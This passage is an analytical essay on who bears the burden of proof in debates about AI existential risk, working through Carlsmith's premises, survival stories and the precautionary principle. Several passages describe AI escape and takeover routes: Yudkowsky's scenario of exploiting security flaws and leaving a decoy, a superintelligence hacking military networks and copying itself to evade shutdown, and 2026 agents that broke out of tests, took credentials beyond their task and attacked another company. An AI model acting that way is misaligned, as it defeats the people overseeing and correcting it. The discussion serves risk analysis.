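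Häggström calls someone a vulgopopperian if they like this asymmetry so much that they see one in every dispute. They put nearly all of the burden of proof on the hypothesis they dislike, and assume the other is true until someone proves them wrong. Häggström wrote the post after his colleagues Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi gave a seminar that attacked his book and Bostrom's for taking superintelligence seriously. Häggström and his colleagues agreed that superintelligence was possible in principle, but disagreed about whether human technology could achieve it by 2100.

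According to Häggström, his colleagues treated superintelligence like a black swan. In their view, people could assume it was out of reach until somebody built it, and any evidence to the contrary showed a "mere logical possibility". For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil had proposed scanning a human brain and copying its structure onto faster hardware, but Lappin and Dubhashi dismissed the whole proposal as soon as someone mentioned one possible complication.

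Häggström then imagines someone who takes the opposite view and argues that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be a reason, such as a mathematical proof that no method could find the right design without searching through an astronomical number of wrong ones. Until someone shows us such an obstacle, this person says, we should assume that superintelligence is achievable. Häggström considers this just as arbitrary, and would give both hypotheses the same burden of proof.

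The forum post *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* argues that danger is the ordinary claim, and that the extremists are those who think AI will be safe. It starts from five "axioms": AI keeps improving, intelligence always helps, nobody knows how to align AI, resources are finite, and people can't stop an AI more intelligent than they are. One commenter replied that everyone thinks their own conclusion follows naturally from the evidence, so by that standard nobody would consider their own claims extraordinary. The commenter is right, and the last axiom assumes much of what the post is trying to show.

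Häggström's argument succeeds against the swan comparison. People can never finish checking every swan, but his two hypotheses only concern the period up to 2100. If research continues freely until then and nobody can build a superintelligence, the sceptics will have been right. So neither hypothesis has the privileged position of "all swans are white".

But an equal burden of proof doesn't make the two hypotheses equally probable. Giving each a 50% chance on that basis would be arbitrary, because the possibilities could just as well be divided into three (superintelligence by 2050, between 2050 and 2100, or not by 2100). Giving each of those a third would raise the chance of superintelligence by 2100 to 67% without any new evidence. Häggström doesn't make this mistake, but his symmetry doesn't establish how probable either hypothesis is.

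Häggström's two hypotheses also concern only whether superintelligence is achievable. A sceptic can accept that it is and still ask for evidence that it would be misaligned, or that people would give it dangerous access. His argument answers critics who assume such machines will never exist, but not those who think people would keep them under control.

Later, on Facebook, someone asked Dubhashi whether even a small probability of superintelligence might deserve attention, given the stakes. Dubhashi compared it to the chance that a black hole would appear at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, and destroy the world. Häggström answered that the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had given strong arguments that this chance was small. Part of their case is that dense stars have survived billions of years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. Nobody has a comparable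 argument that the danger from AI is small.

Dubhashi asked whether people must calculate the probability of every scenario, however crazy, before they may call other things more pressing. Nobody could do that, and Häggström's answer gives no rule for deciding which scenarios deserve a study like the one about black holes. A reasonable rule would be to study the scenarios that people have some specific reason to expect. Dubhashi's question was fair by that rule in 2017, when most of the reasons were theoretical, but it is less persuasive now that AI systems have broken out of several tests.

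### Does uncertainty favour safety?

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued against predictions of AI doom by saying that nobody can predict what AI will do to the world. Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), named after Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution. The fallacy is to say that a situation is completely uncertain and conclude, "Therefore, it'll be fine." Alexander thinks people had long made the same mistake about when powerful AI would arrive. They had no idea when it would come, so they behaved as if it were far away, and AI then advanced faster than most of them expected.

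Cowen's argument has a more reasonable version. In the discussion under the forum post *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk*, a reader didn't understand how uncertainty could count against risk, and someone replied that Cowen meant any *particular* risk. If the future could go in a hundred equally likely ways, each has only a 1% chance, and someone who insists on one of them is almost certainly wrong.

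This is a good objection to detailed stories about how AI will kill everyone, but not to a general worry about losing control of AI. If people lose control in 30 of the hundred futures, the risk of losing control is 30%, even though each story about how it happens has only a 1% chance of being true. Uncertainty doesn't establish whether the number of bad futures is 30 or 1. As another commenter noted, radical uncertainty about AI should make pessimists more optimistic as well as optimists more pessimistic.

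*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, in its exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, makes the opposite error. It questions why the chance of AI developing at a pace people could survive would be above 90%. That puts the risk at 10% or more without any reason for choosing that number. Hanson uses historical trends to estimate how often such things happen, and objects that his critic calls this arbitrary while offering nothing better than uncertainty. Hanson's trends may be the wrong ones, but other people could check them.

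### The same dispute in numbers

Much of the quarrel over the burden of proof is really about how probable the danger was before anyone looked at a particular piece of evidence. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, separates that starting point from the effect of the evidence. Let $D$ be the claim that the danger is real, for instance that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe unless people do much more to prevent it, and let $E$ be the evidence. Then

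$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(\neg D \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid \neg D)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(\neg D)}.$$

The last fraction is the odds that the danger is real before considering the evidence, which come from the *prior* probability. The fraction before it is how many times more likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't.

Suppose this number is 20. A sceptic with a prior of 0.1% starts at odds of 1 to 999, and the evidence raises them to 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%. Someone with a prior of 10% starts at odds of 1 to 9, which become 20 to 9, or about 69%. Both have seen the same evidence and calculated correctly, but the sceptic still thinks the danger very unlikely while the other now thinks it probable.

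The rule that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence therefore has a sound basis. To go from 0.1% to even 50%, the sceptic would need evidence 999 times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. But such evidence doesn't have to look impressive. We believe a newspaper's report of a winning lottery number, although the odds against that number were millions to one, because the paper would hardly ever print that exact number by mistake. Modest pieces of evidence can also add up. Three independent pieces, each 20 times more likely if the danger is real, would raise the sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to about 89%. The incidents of 2026 are not independent, since several of them involved similar training and badly isolated tests.

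People can also disagree about how strong the evidence is. A sceptic might say that agents trained to cheat would have attacked Hugging Face whether or not AI could ever cause a catastrophe. In that case, the attack might be only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, and it would raise someone's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 10% to about 14%.

Bayes' theorem also limits what people who warn of the danger can claim. They sometimes treat an AI system's misbehaviour as a sign of danger and its good behaviour as a sign that it is hiding its aims, but the two can't both make the danger more probable. Suppose a system would behave well in a test 95% of the time if the danger isn't real and 80% of the time if it is, because a deceptive system would also often behave well. If the prior probability of danger is 10%, bad behaviour raises it to about 31%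 and good behaviour lowers it to about 8.6%, so good behaviour in this example is weak evidence of safety.

### Which past cases are like AI?

Saying "my prior is low" instead of "you have the burden of proof" makes a disagreement clearer but doesn't settle it, because the other person can answer that their prior is high. Both people then need reasons for their priors, and they usually draw those reasons from past cases that they think resemble AI.

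Sceptics tend to compare AI with other new technologies. Under a simple formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something has never happened in $n$ similar cases, the chance that it happens in the next one is $1/(n+2)$. If 998 earlier technologies were like AI and none of them caused a catastrophe by escaping human control, this gives 0.1%. If only eight were enough like AI to count, it gives 10%. The two priors in the invented example could therefore both come from a perfect safety record and differ only in how many technologies count as similar to AI. The formula also assumes at the start that every failure rate is equally likely, which probably makes the risk too high when there are few cases. With no earlier cases, it gives a 50% chance even to a claim as unlikely as the existence of Russell's teapot.

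People who warn of the danger more often compare AI with a rival. In 2021 the AI researcher Alex Flint gave an argument meant to assume as little as possible, which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reduces to four premises: highly capable AI is likely this century; rapid shifts in power have historically brought existential danger; companies deploy AI for profit and without coordination; and prudence calls for caution. The comparison rests on the second premise. If AI belongs in the same category as the arrival of Europeans in the Americas, or of modern humans among the Neanderthals, disaster for the less powerful side is an ordinary outcome.

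This comparison also has problems. Europeans arrived with their own aims and with diseases that killed much of the local population, whereas developers train AI systems and can test them before release. Armies may be a better comparison, because they too are more powerful than the governments that create them and are meant to obey. In some countries soldiers have repeatedly overthrown the government, and in others they haven't tried for centuries. These cases suggest that the risk is well above 0.1% and depends heavily on how people organise control. But unlike AI systems, soldiers need salaries and have families in the country they might damage, so the comparison isn't close enough to estimate the risk from AI numerically.

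Public opinion is poor evidence about the danger of AI, though some people use it to decide which claim is extraordinary. A commenter under *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* observes that most people already believe AI is dangerous, which would make optimism the strange view. That might be a reason for optimists to explain themselves in public, but many of the people who believe AI is dangerous may be thinking of lost jobs or faked videos rather than a catastrophe.

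### What evidence could there be before a catastrophe?

Andreessen's question about how anyone would know that a danger zone was near deserves an answer. Nobody could learn from human extinction after it happened, but most arguments that it could happen describe earlier steps that people can observe.

The revised study by Truong and colleagues compares Andreessen's argument with one that Eliezer Yudkowsky made on the same podcast. Yudkowsky argued that the critical moment comes when an AI system can deceive its operators, talk its way out or get past security. He said companies were training AI on computers connected to the internet, so a system that could find security flaws would be able to get out. It would rather exploit a flaw than ask people for help, because asking is slow and might alert them. Once it was on less closely watched computers, it could improve itself unobserved until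 it could kill everyone, and it would leave a decoy behind to hide its escape. Truong and colleagues trace the disagreement to whether arguments like this have any testable content and whether the escape makes sense.

The early steps were testable, and some of them happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents found flaws, reached the internet and broke into another company. The later steps didn't happen, since the agents didn't secretly improve themselves and depended on OpenAI's computers throughout. So Andreessen was wrong to say that such arguments make no testable predictions, but he has a point about the last step, which nobody could safely test. The success of the early predictions is weaker evidence if sceptics would have made them too. At least some would not have, since Narayanan and Kapoor had written that keeping AI under control didn't seem particularly hard.

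Truong and colleagues argue that people in the wider dispute over existential risk disagree mainly about causes and little about values. They compare the AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, who disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good AI systems can stop rogue ones, and whether people would get a second chance after a serious failure. Truong and colleagues consider all three questions researchable. This seems right for the first two, and LeCun's position implies that some findings should change his mind, for example a sudden jump in ability that left existing safeguards useless. The third is harder to research, because recovering from small failures shows little about whether people could recover from a very large one.

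It is less clear what could change Yampolskiy's mind. He argues that controlling a superintelligence forever would be like building a perpetual motion machine, since the software would need to stay free of serious bugs for a century or more and no test can guarantee that. No test result could therefore refute his argument. But we can't infer how likely a failure is from the lack of a guarantee. Engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will never fall either, though some bridges are much safer than others.

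Sceptics can be equally hard to persuade. In a comment under Häggström's post, one of them accused him of having a locked-in position. Häggström replied that, unlike his critic, he had no strong opinion about which of his two hypotheses was true, and asked who was really locked in. The sceptic then granted that they both were, compared the fear of superintelligence to a religious belief and wrote that, unless new evidence turned up, "there is no argument that can bring me to the other side". This is less stubborn than it sounds because it leaves room for new evidence, and a lot of it has appeared since 2017, but the sceptic didn't specify what would count.

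## Does the burden change with how the argument is divided into steps?

People who disagree about the risk of an AI catastrophe can find out where they disagree by dividing the question into steps and giving each step a probability. But they can divide it in more than one way, and the choice seems to determine who has the harder job. In one version the person warning of catastrophe has to defend every step, while in another the optimist has to find one step that will hold.

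### Six premises that must all hold

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the worry into six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave each a rough probability:

1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that have "advanced capability", make plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people (65%).
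2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems of this kind that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems that people deploy will seek power in ways that together cause over a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
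6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The result is

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051,$$

or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, without saying which premises had moved.

A system has advanced capability, in Carlsmith's sense, if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It can be mediocre at everything else, and it can consist of many smaller systems working together. Carlsmith says this requires neither superintelligence nor "human-level AI" as people often define it, so a critic who rejects only superintelligence hasn't rejected his first premise. He deliberately set the bar low, which means some systems that meet it might not be very threatening, and he doubts that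 any threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

Companies might get the same work from specialised systems that don't plan, so he doesn't give the second premise a higher probability. He finds the third especially hard to judge, because ordinary testing should reveal many problems unless a system actively deceives its testers. On the fifth, he points out that a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human power.

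The first four premises in his chain also give an estimate for a lesser disaster. They multiply to 13.5%, so on his original figures power-seeking AI is more than twice as likely to cause a trillion dollars of damage as to cause an existential catastrophe. Damage on that scale need not kill ten million people, but it would be hundreds of times the threshold that Stix and colleagues use for bounded loss of control.

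Separate premises also make it easier to see where the evidence is weak. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, checked several steps of a similar argument and found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals. In a boat-racing game, for example, an agent earned the most points by going in circles and crashing instead of finishing the race. But Hadshar found no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power, and called the evidence as a whole "concerning but inconclusive". The agents that collected credentials beyond their task in July 2026 are arguably such an example. They support Carlsmith's third and fourth premises more than his fifth, since they did not come close to disempowering anyone.

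### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne begin *AI Survival Stories* with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each premise can fail in two ways, which gives four "survival stories". Humanity needs only one of them to come true. By "extremely powerful" they mean able to threaten humanity's survival, so millions of human-level AIs in charge of weapons and much of the economy could qualify. They say this approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who have to explain how humanity will survive and can't merely criticise the arguments for danger.

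In the first story, *technical plateau*, the science turns out to be too hard. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because AI might speed up its own improvement, because large numbers of ordinary AIs might be dangerous enough, and because performance has so far improved predictably with more computing power. Sceptics can answer that larger language models may never learn to plan well, or that developers will run out of human-written text. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they are asking about the next few thousand years, and that such obstacles matter less over millennia than over decades. That is a fair reply, but someone asking about the next fifty years can still take the obstacles seriously.

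In *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. Decision-makers would have to agree that the danger outweighs the benefits, and then cooperate even though each could gain by continuing the research. An accident might lead to a ban if AI had clearly caused it and no small fix would prevent another. The Hindenburg disaster, for example, ended airship development. But cars kill over a million people a year and remain legal. Also, none of the precedents shows that a ban could last a thousand years.

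The third story is *alignment*, in a weak sense that would include an AI that cared only about obscure mathematics or left for another planet. But companies want AI workers that help them beat other companies, and almost any AI would compete with people for energy and for control over itself. If an AI did leave, its developers would build another that stayed.

The last story is *oversight*, in which people reliably detect and disable any system that plans to destroy them. Every safeguard depends on people or machines that sometimes fail, and small risks add up. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of destruction is about 4% over 45 years but 95% over 3,000. If the yearly risk began at 0.1% and halved every twenty years, the total would never rise above about 3%. People could therefore survive for a long time without perfect safety, as long as safety keeps improving. Cappelen and colleagues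 expect safety to fluctuate instead, because AI systems will sometimes gain new abilities before anyone has learned to control them.

To estimate the risk, they multiply the chances that each story fails, assuming that the earlier ones have failed already. Five imaginary people get very different answers:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
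| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (The paper attaches this ratio to the chance of survival by mistake. There the ratio is only about three.)

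The three philosophers conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. If there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus saves humanity, an optimist needs a chance of more than 75% that alignment or oversight works in the remaining cases to keep the risk below 5%. They consider this quite a strong position, but it is weaker than it sounds, because a 50% chance for alignment and a 50% chance for oversight already give 75%.

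Their figures also aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%. They cover thousands of years, while his covers only the period up to 2070, and they include terrorists using AI to destroy humanity, which he leaves out. So the same person could consistently accept 5% for his question and 50% for theirs.

### Does turning the question round move the burden?

If a catastrophe requires six things, the failure of any one prevents it, so each premise can be turned into a "survival story", a way that catastrophe is avoided. Carlsmith rewrites his own argument this way in an appendix. The first story is that nobody will be able to build the relevant systems by 2070 (35%), and the second is that there won't be strong incentives to build them (20%). The chance that at least one of the six comes true is about 95%, the same chance of avoiding catastrophe as in his original version.

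How the argument is divided affects which side seems to lose when nobody gives any reasons. Carlsmith argues for catastrophe from six premises, so if none of them is defended, his warning seems unproven. "AI Survival Stories" instead lists four ways humanity might survive, so if none of those is defended, catastrophe seems to follow. Someone who merely doubts Carlsmith's argument still has nothing to prove, however the question is worded.

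But anyone who states an overall probability is also committed to probabilities for the steps, and each form of the argument makes a different side's commitments easier to see. Someone who puts the risk at 1% on Cappelen and colleagues' question must give each of the four stories, on average, about a 68% chance. Someone who puts Carlsmith's risk at 50% must give each of the six premises, including the one about trillion-dollar damage, an average of about 89%. Both might have good reasons for those numbers, and it is fair to ask what the reasons are.

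### Chains that are too long and lists that are too generous

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, and put the chance at 2%. Trump won, and Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses the forecast to illustrate a general mistake. Six stages at 50% each give 1.6%, so a forecaster who is reluctant to go much above 50% on any stage will get a tiny number for nearly anything.

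Trump's victory doesn't prove that Silver was wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but Yudkowsky's explanation of how Silver erred, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is plausible. To judge a later stage, one has to imagine that all the earlier ones have already happened. Silver probably pictured the Trump he knew in August competing in the spring, when he should have pictured a Trump who kept winning. By late March, betting markets gave Trump about 75%, which Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* breaks down into roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance at the convention. People who have learned to distrust confident forecasts may find such numbers hard to write down, even when the numbers are right.

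Raising the probability of each of Carlsmith's four middle premises by ten percentage points doubles his estimate to 10.4%, and lowering each by ten cuts it to 2.1%. When he tried low and high values for all his premises, his estimates ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also tried a version with only three premises (65%, 35% and 20%), which again came to roughly 5%, but he admits that this is a weak check because he was already used to his first set of numbers.

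Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is still valid. If a catastrophe needs six things to happen, a forecaster who guesses its probability directly can easily forget some of them. Imagining that the earlier steps have happened also doesn't always make the later ones seem more likely. For example, a trillion-dollar disaster would frighten governments, which is a reason to give Carlsmith's fifth premise a lower probability.

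Survival stories are open to the same mistake, because the risk is calculated by multiplying the chances that each story fails. Suppose alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance of working, and both depend on whether AI companies are careful. Each works 80% of the time if the companies are careful and 20% if they are careless, and the two cases are equally likely. The chance that both fail is then 34%, not the 25% it would be if they were independent. Adding four more stories, each with a 50% chance, would cut the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25% to 0.4%, even if no one had a reason to believe them.

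An estimate based on a chain of steps can also be too low because it leaves out other routes to the same disaster. Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound for this reason, and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that doesn't fit all six premises. He deliberately omits catastrophes in which AI never seeks power. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accounts for such cases by adding two probabilities, the chance of an existential outcome through a specified catastrophe and the chance of one without it. When an estimate is based on survival stories, leaving out routes makes the risk too high, since humanity might survive in a way that nobody listed.

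Listing more routes, as Sotala does, is the obvious remedy, but it can inflate the estimate. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this error as the opposite of Yudkowsky's fallacy. If someone lists ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening is about 40%. If each really has a 1% chance, it is under 10%. Few people feel sure enough to say that a route they have just heard described has a 1% chance rather than a 5% chance, so a long list can make almost anything look likely.

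A vivid description makes this worse. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* notes that people sometimes judge two things more likely to happen together than one of them is alone, though this can never be true. "An AI system causes a pandemic" may sound less believable than "an AI system breaks into a laboratory's computers, orders genetic material under a false name and causes a pandemic", although the second is one way the first could happen. Optimists can make the same mistake with a detailed story about a treaty that prevents catastrophe.

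Engineers often avoid choosing between a chain and a list by drawing a fault tree, a diagram that shows which failures must occur together and which are alternatives. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* applied this method to superintelligence in 2016. A fault tree prevents some arithmetic mistakes, but people still have to agree on what goes into it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that for catastrophic AI risks, both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the most important numbers are still contested.

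### The checkpoints argument

Some well-known sceptics give humanity several chances to survive within a single story. Swoboda and colleagues, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent and all-powerful computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips until the whole economy was automated, so it would try to keep them alive. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice a hostile AI and turn off the computers. (By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, mainly from misuse.)

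According to the reconstructed argument, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only if people built it, gave up control of the resources it needs, automated the economy, gave it access to weapons of mass destruction, and then failed to shut it down. People could intervene at each of these checkpoints, so they could prevent the catastrophe. If there were five independent checkpoints and each had a 50% chance of stopping a threat, only about 3% of threats would get through.

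Swoboda and colleagues answer that four of the five checkpoints come too late. A superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into military networks rather than wait to be given access, and store copies of itself before anyone tried to shut it down. These four checkpoints would then all fail for the same reason. In the invented example, only the first checkpoint would remain, and the share of threats that get through would rise from 3% to 50%.

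They consider the first checkpoint more promising, but it requires people to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and agree not to. Developers understand little of how their systems work inside, new abilities have appeared unexpectedly, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the risks. In 2023 no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had called for. That evidence is weaker now that OpenAI has paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face, but a temporary pause by one company in response to an incident is much less than everyone agreeing in advance.

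Also, being able to prevent something doesn't make people likely to prevent it. A smoker can quit on any day, and smoking still kills millions of people a year. The risk could therefore be high even if every premise of the checkpoints argument is true.

The argument is more convincing for less capable AI. A system no more capable than a large company can't be expected to hack every army or survive every attempt to switch it off, so electricity, access to weapons and the off switch are real obstacles. The answer from Swoboda and colleagues works because it assumes superintelligence, and it is much weaker if the critic can doubt that superintelligence will exist. Checkpoints offer less protection against passive loss of control. An automated economy would arrive through thousands of separate business decisions, none of which would require anyone to decide whether humanity should give up control.

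### What remains without superintelligence

Dividing the question by capability can show how much of the risk depends on superintelligence. In the invented example below, each capability band compares the most capable AI that exists by some date with large companies and states. An "attempt" means a misaligned system tries something that could kill ten million people, and "success" means it kills that many.

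| Capability | Chance of this band | Chance of an attempt | Chance of success | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below institutions | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.06% |
| Comparable to institutions | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| Far above institutions | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2% |

The total is about 2.3%, and nearly 90% of it comes from the top band. If a sceptic is certain that AI will never become far more capable than human institutions, and moves that band's 0.2 to the middle one, the total falls to about 0.5%. This removes most of the risk, but a one-in-200 chance of ten million deaths is still high enough to worry about.

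The chance of success in the middle band now matters most. If it were 20% instead of 5%, the sceptic's total would be 1.7%, not much below the original figure. Someone arguing that AI short of superintelligence poses little danger should therefore concentrate on what AI roughly as strong as an institution could do against prepared defenders.

The kind of harm matters too. For an existential catastrophe, the chance of success might be zero in the bottom band, 0.1% in the middle and 40% at the top. The total would be 1.6%, and moving the top band's probability to the middle would reduce it about 200-fold, to 0.008%. On these numbers, if the sceptic is right about superintelligence, the existential risk almost disappears, but a fifth of the risk of ten million deaths remains.

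## Who should have to justify acting before the facts are known?

A sceptic who puts the chance of ten million deaths at one in 200 doesn't believe that AI will cause a catastrophe, but may still want governments to guard against one, just as people insure houses that they don't expect to burn down. Someone else may think a catastrophe quite likely but oppose a particular law because it would do nothing to prevent one. So people who agree on how likely a catastrophe is can still disagree about who should have to justify building or restricting an AI system while the facts are uncertain.

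### When is a restriction worth its cost?

Let $p$ be the probability of a catastrophe if nobody imposes the restriction, and $f$ the share of that risk the restriction would remove. Let $L$ be the loss from the catastrophe and $C$ the cost of the restriction, in the same units. On average, the restriction is worthwhile when

$$p \times f \times L > C.$$

Suppose the loss is 1,000, the cost is 1 and the restriction halves the risk. The restriction is worthwhile if $p$ is above $1/(0.5 \times 1{,}000)$, or 0.2%. Someone who puts $p$ at 1% is 99% sure there will be no catastrophe, but still expects the restriction to save five times what it costs.

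The same rule can count against people who fear the worst. If $p$ is 20% but the restriction removes only a thousandth of the risk, it saves 0.2 on average and costs 1. If a restriction that removes half the risk costs 20 instead of 1, the threshold rises from 0.2% to 4%. How much evidence people should demand therefore depends on the proposal. A halt to all research needs far more evidence than a duty to report accidents, which costs little.

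In the rule, $p$ is the probability of catastrophe without the precaution. Forecasters who expect people to take precautions may give a much lower number, which is easy to use by mistake. A reader's comment under an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor gives the example of an asteroid. If astronomers were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but someone would still need to deflect the asteroids. The commenter adds that AI has no clear baseline without precautions, since companies make their products controllable for ordinary commercial reasons, and concludes that probabilities are useless here. But probabilities can still help people judge a single restriction, because they need only compare the risk with and without it, and don't have to imagine a world in which nobody tries to make AI safe.

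In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) similarly argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI and how societies govern it, and he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice".

### Delay and concentrated power

Restricting AI also delays its benefits. Suppose a one-year delay would postpone medical advances that save 100,000 lives a year. Reducing the chance of a catastrophe that kills ten million people by one percentage point would also save 100,000 lives on average, so a delay that reduced the risk by that much would save as many lives as it lost, counting only deaths. Amodei gives the benefits of AI as one of his reasons for calling a pause undesirable.

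Delay has the advantage that people can end it when better evidence arrives, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. But patients who die while waiting for a treatment can't be brought back either, so delay isn't harmless.

A restriction can also create a new danger. If a licence to train powerful AI cost so much that only three companies could afford one, those companies might gain enormous influence, and so might the officials who granted the licences. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports OpenAI's argument that competition helps prevent power from concentrating in a single organisation. OpenAI would be among the likeliest to hold such a licence, so it is arguing against an arrangement that might benefit it.

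If a restriction adds a probability $q$ of some other disaster with loss $M$, the rule becomes

$$p \times f \times L > C + q \times M.$$

Suppose the restriction in the earlier example adds a 0.1% chance of a permanent dictatorship as bad as the catastrophe. That adds 1 to the cost and doubles the threshold to 0.4%. But leaving AI unrestricted could also concentrate power, for instance if one company's systems began to improve themselves before anyone else's did. If the restriction made dictatorship less likely overall, $q$ would be negative and the threshold would fall.

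### The precautionary principle

Many people who want action before the facts are known appeal to the precautionary principle. Its best-known version comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment in 1992. Under that version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity.

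Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply the precautionary principle to human extinction from AI. They argue that it is a general principle of international law and, together with the human right to life, obliges states to regulate AI even though scientists don't agree on how probable the threat is. They note that most experts who warn of extinction consider it too uncertain to dismiss rather than likely.

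They also say that people generally agree the risk is above zero. But nearly everything carries some risk, including a new kind of bread, so that can't create a duty to regulate. Acting is justified only if there is some reason to think the risk is large enough or the downsides of the precaution are small enough.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that in its strong form it forbids every course of action, because each one carries some risk. If a government bans nuclear power because it might cause an accident, people may burn more coal, which pollutes the air. If regulators keep a new drug off the market until they are sure it is harmless, some of the patients who needed it will die. In both cases, the principle would rule out the precaution as well as the thing it was meant to prevent. Sunstein thought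 people miss this because they notice only some of the risks.

His objection applies to AI too. A ban on advanced AI might cause deaths by slowing medical research, or leave the technology to a more reckless government. Anyone who demands proof of safety before advanced AI is built could, by the same standard, demand it before a ban passes.

But Sunstein objects to one-sided precaution, which is no reason to ignore catastrophes. In the same book he proposed a narrower principle for the worst risks. It calls for special precautions where nobody can assign reliable probabilities, as long as people also consider what they give up by taking those precautions and what new dangers the precautions create. This principle is close to the rule above but gives extra weight to the worst outcome. It still requires a judgement about $p$, and critics of AI policy doubt that anybody can make one.

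### Are the risk estimates good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on estimates of existential risk from AI. They see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic. One is to count similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI. Another is to calculate the risk from a well-tested theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids, because small impacts are common and physics relates an asteroid's size to how often one hits Earth, but there is no such theory of technology and government. The third is personal judgement, which they describe as feelings dressed up as numbers.

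These judgements differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's late-2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. Among "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, the median was 0.38%, and a quarter gave numbers close to zero. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

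A good record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of very unlikely events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. Telling from their scores which one is better would take on the order of 100 million predictions under one common scoring method and a trillion under another. Under the rule above, the threshold in the first example was 0.2%, so the forecasts of someone who never goes below 1% would always support that restriction, however small the real danger was.

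The blogger titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* why counting deaths wouldn't help us estimate the chance that AI causes extinction. AI has caused few deaths so far, so projecting from them would probably give a very low chance, but that estimate would apply to today's systems and not the ones people worry about.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on moral grounds that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that it should not limit freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They say the burden of evidence is therefore "asymmetric". People who want restrictive policies have to justify their risk estimates, including against the suspicion that they are too high, while people who want no restriction don't have to justify low estimates.

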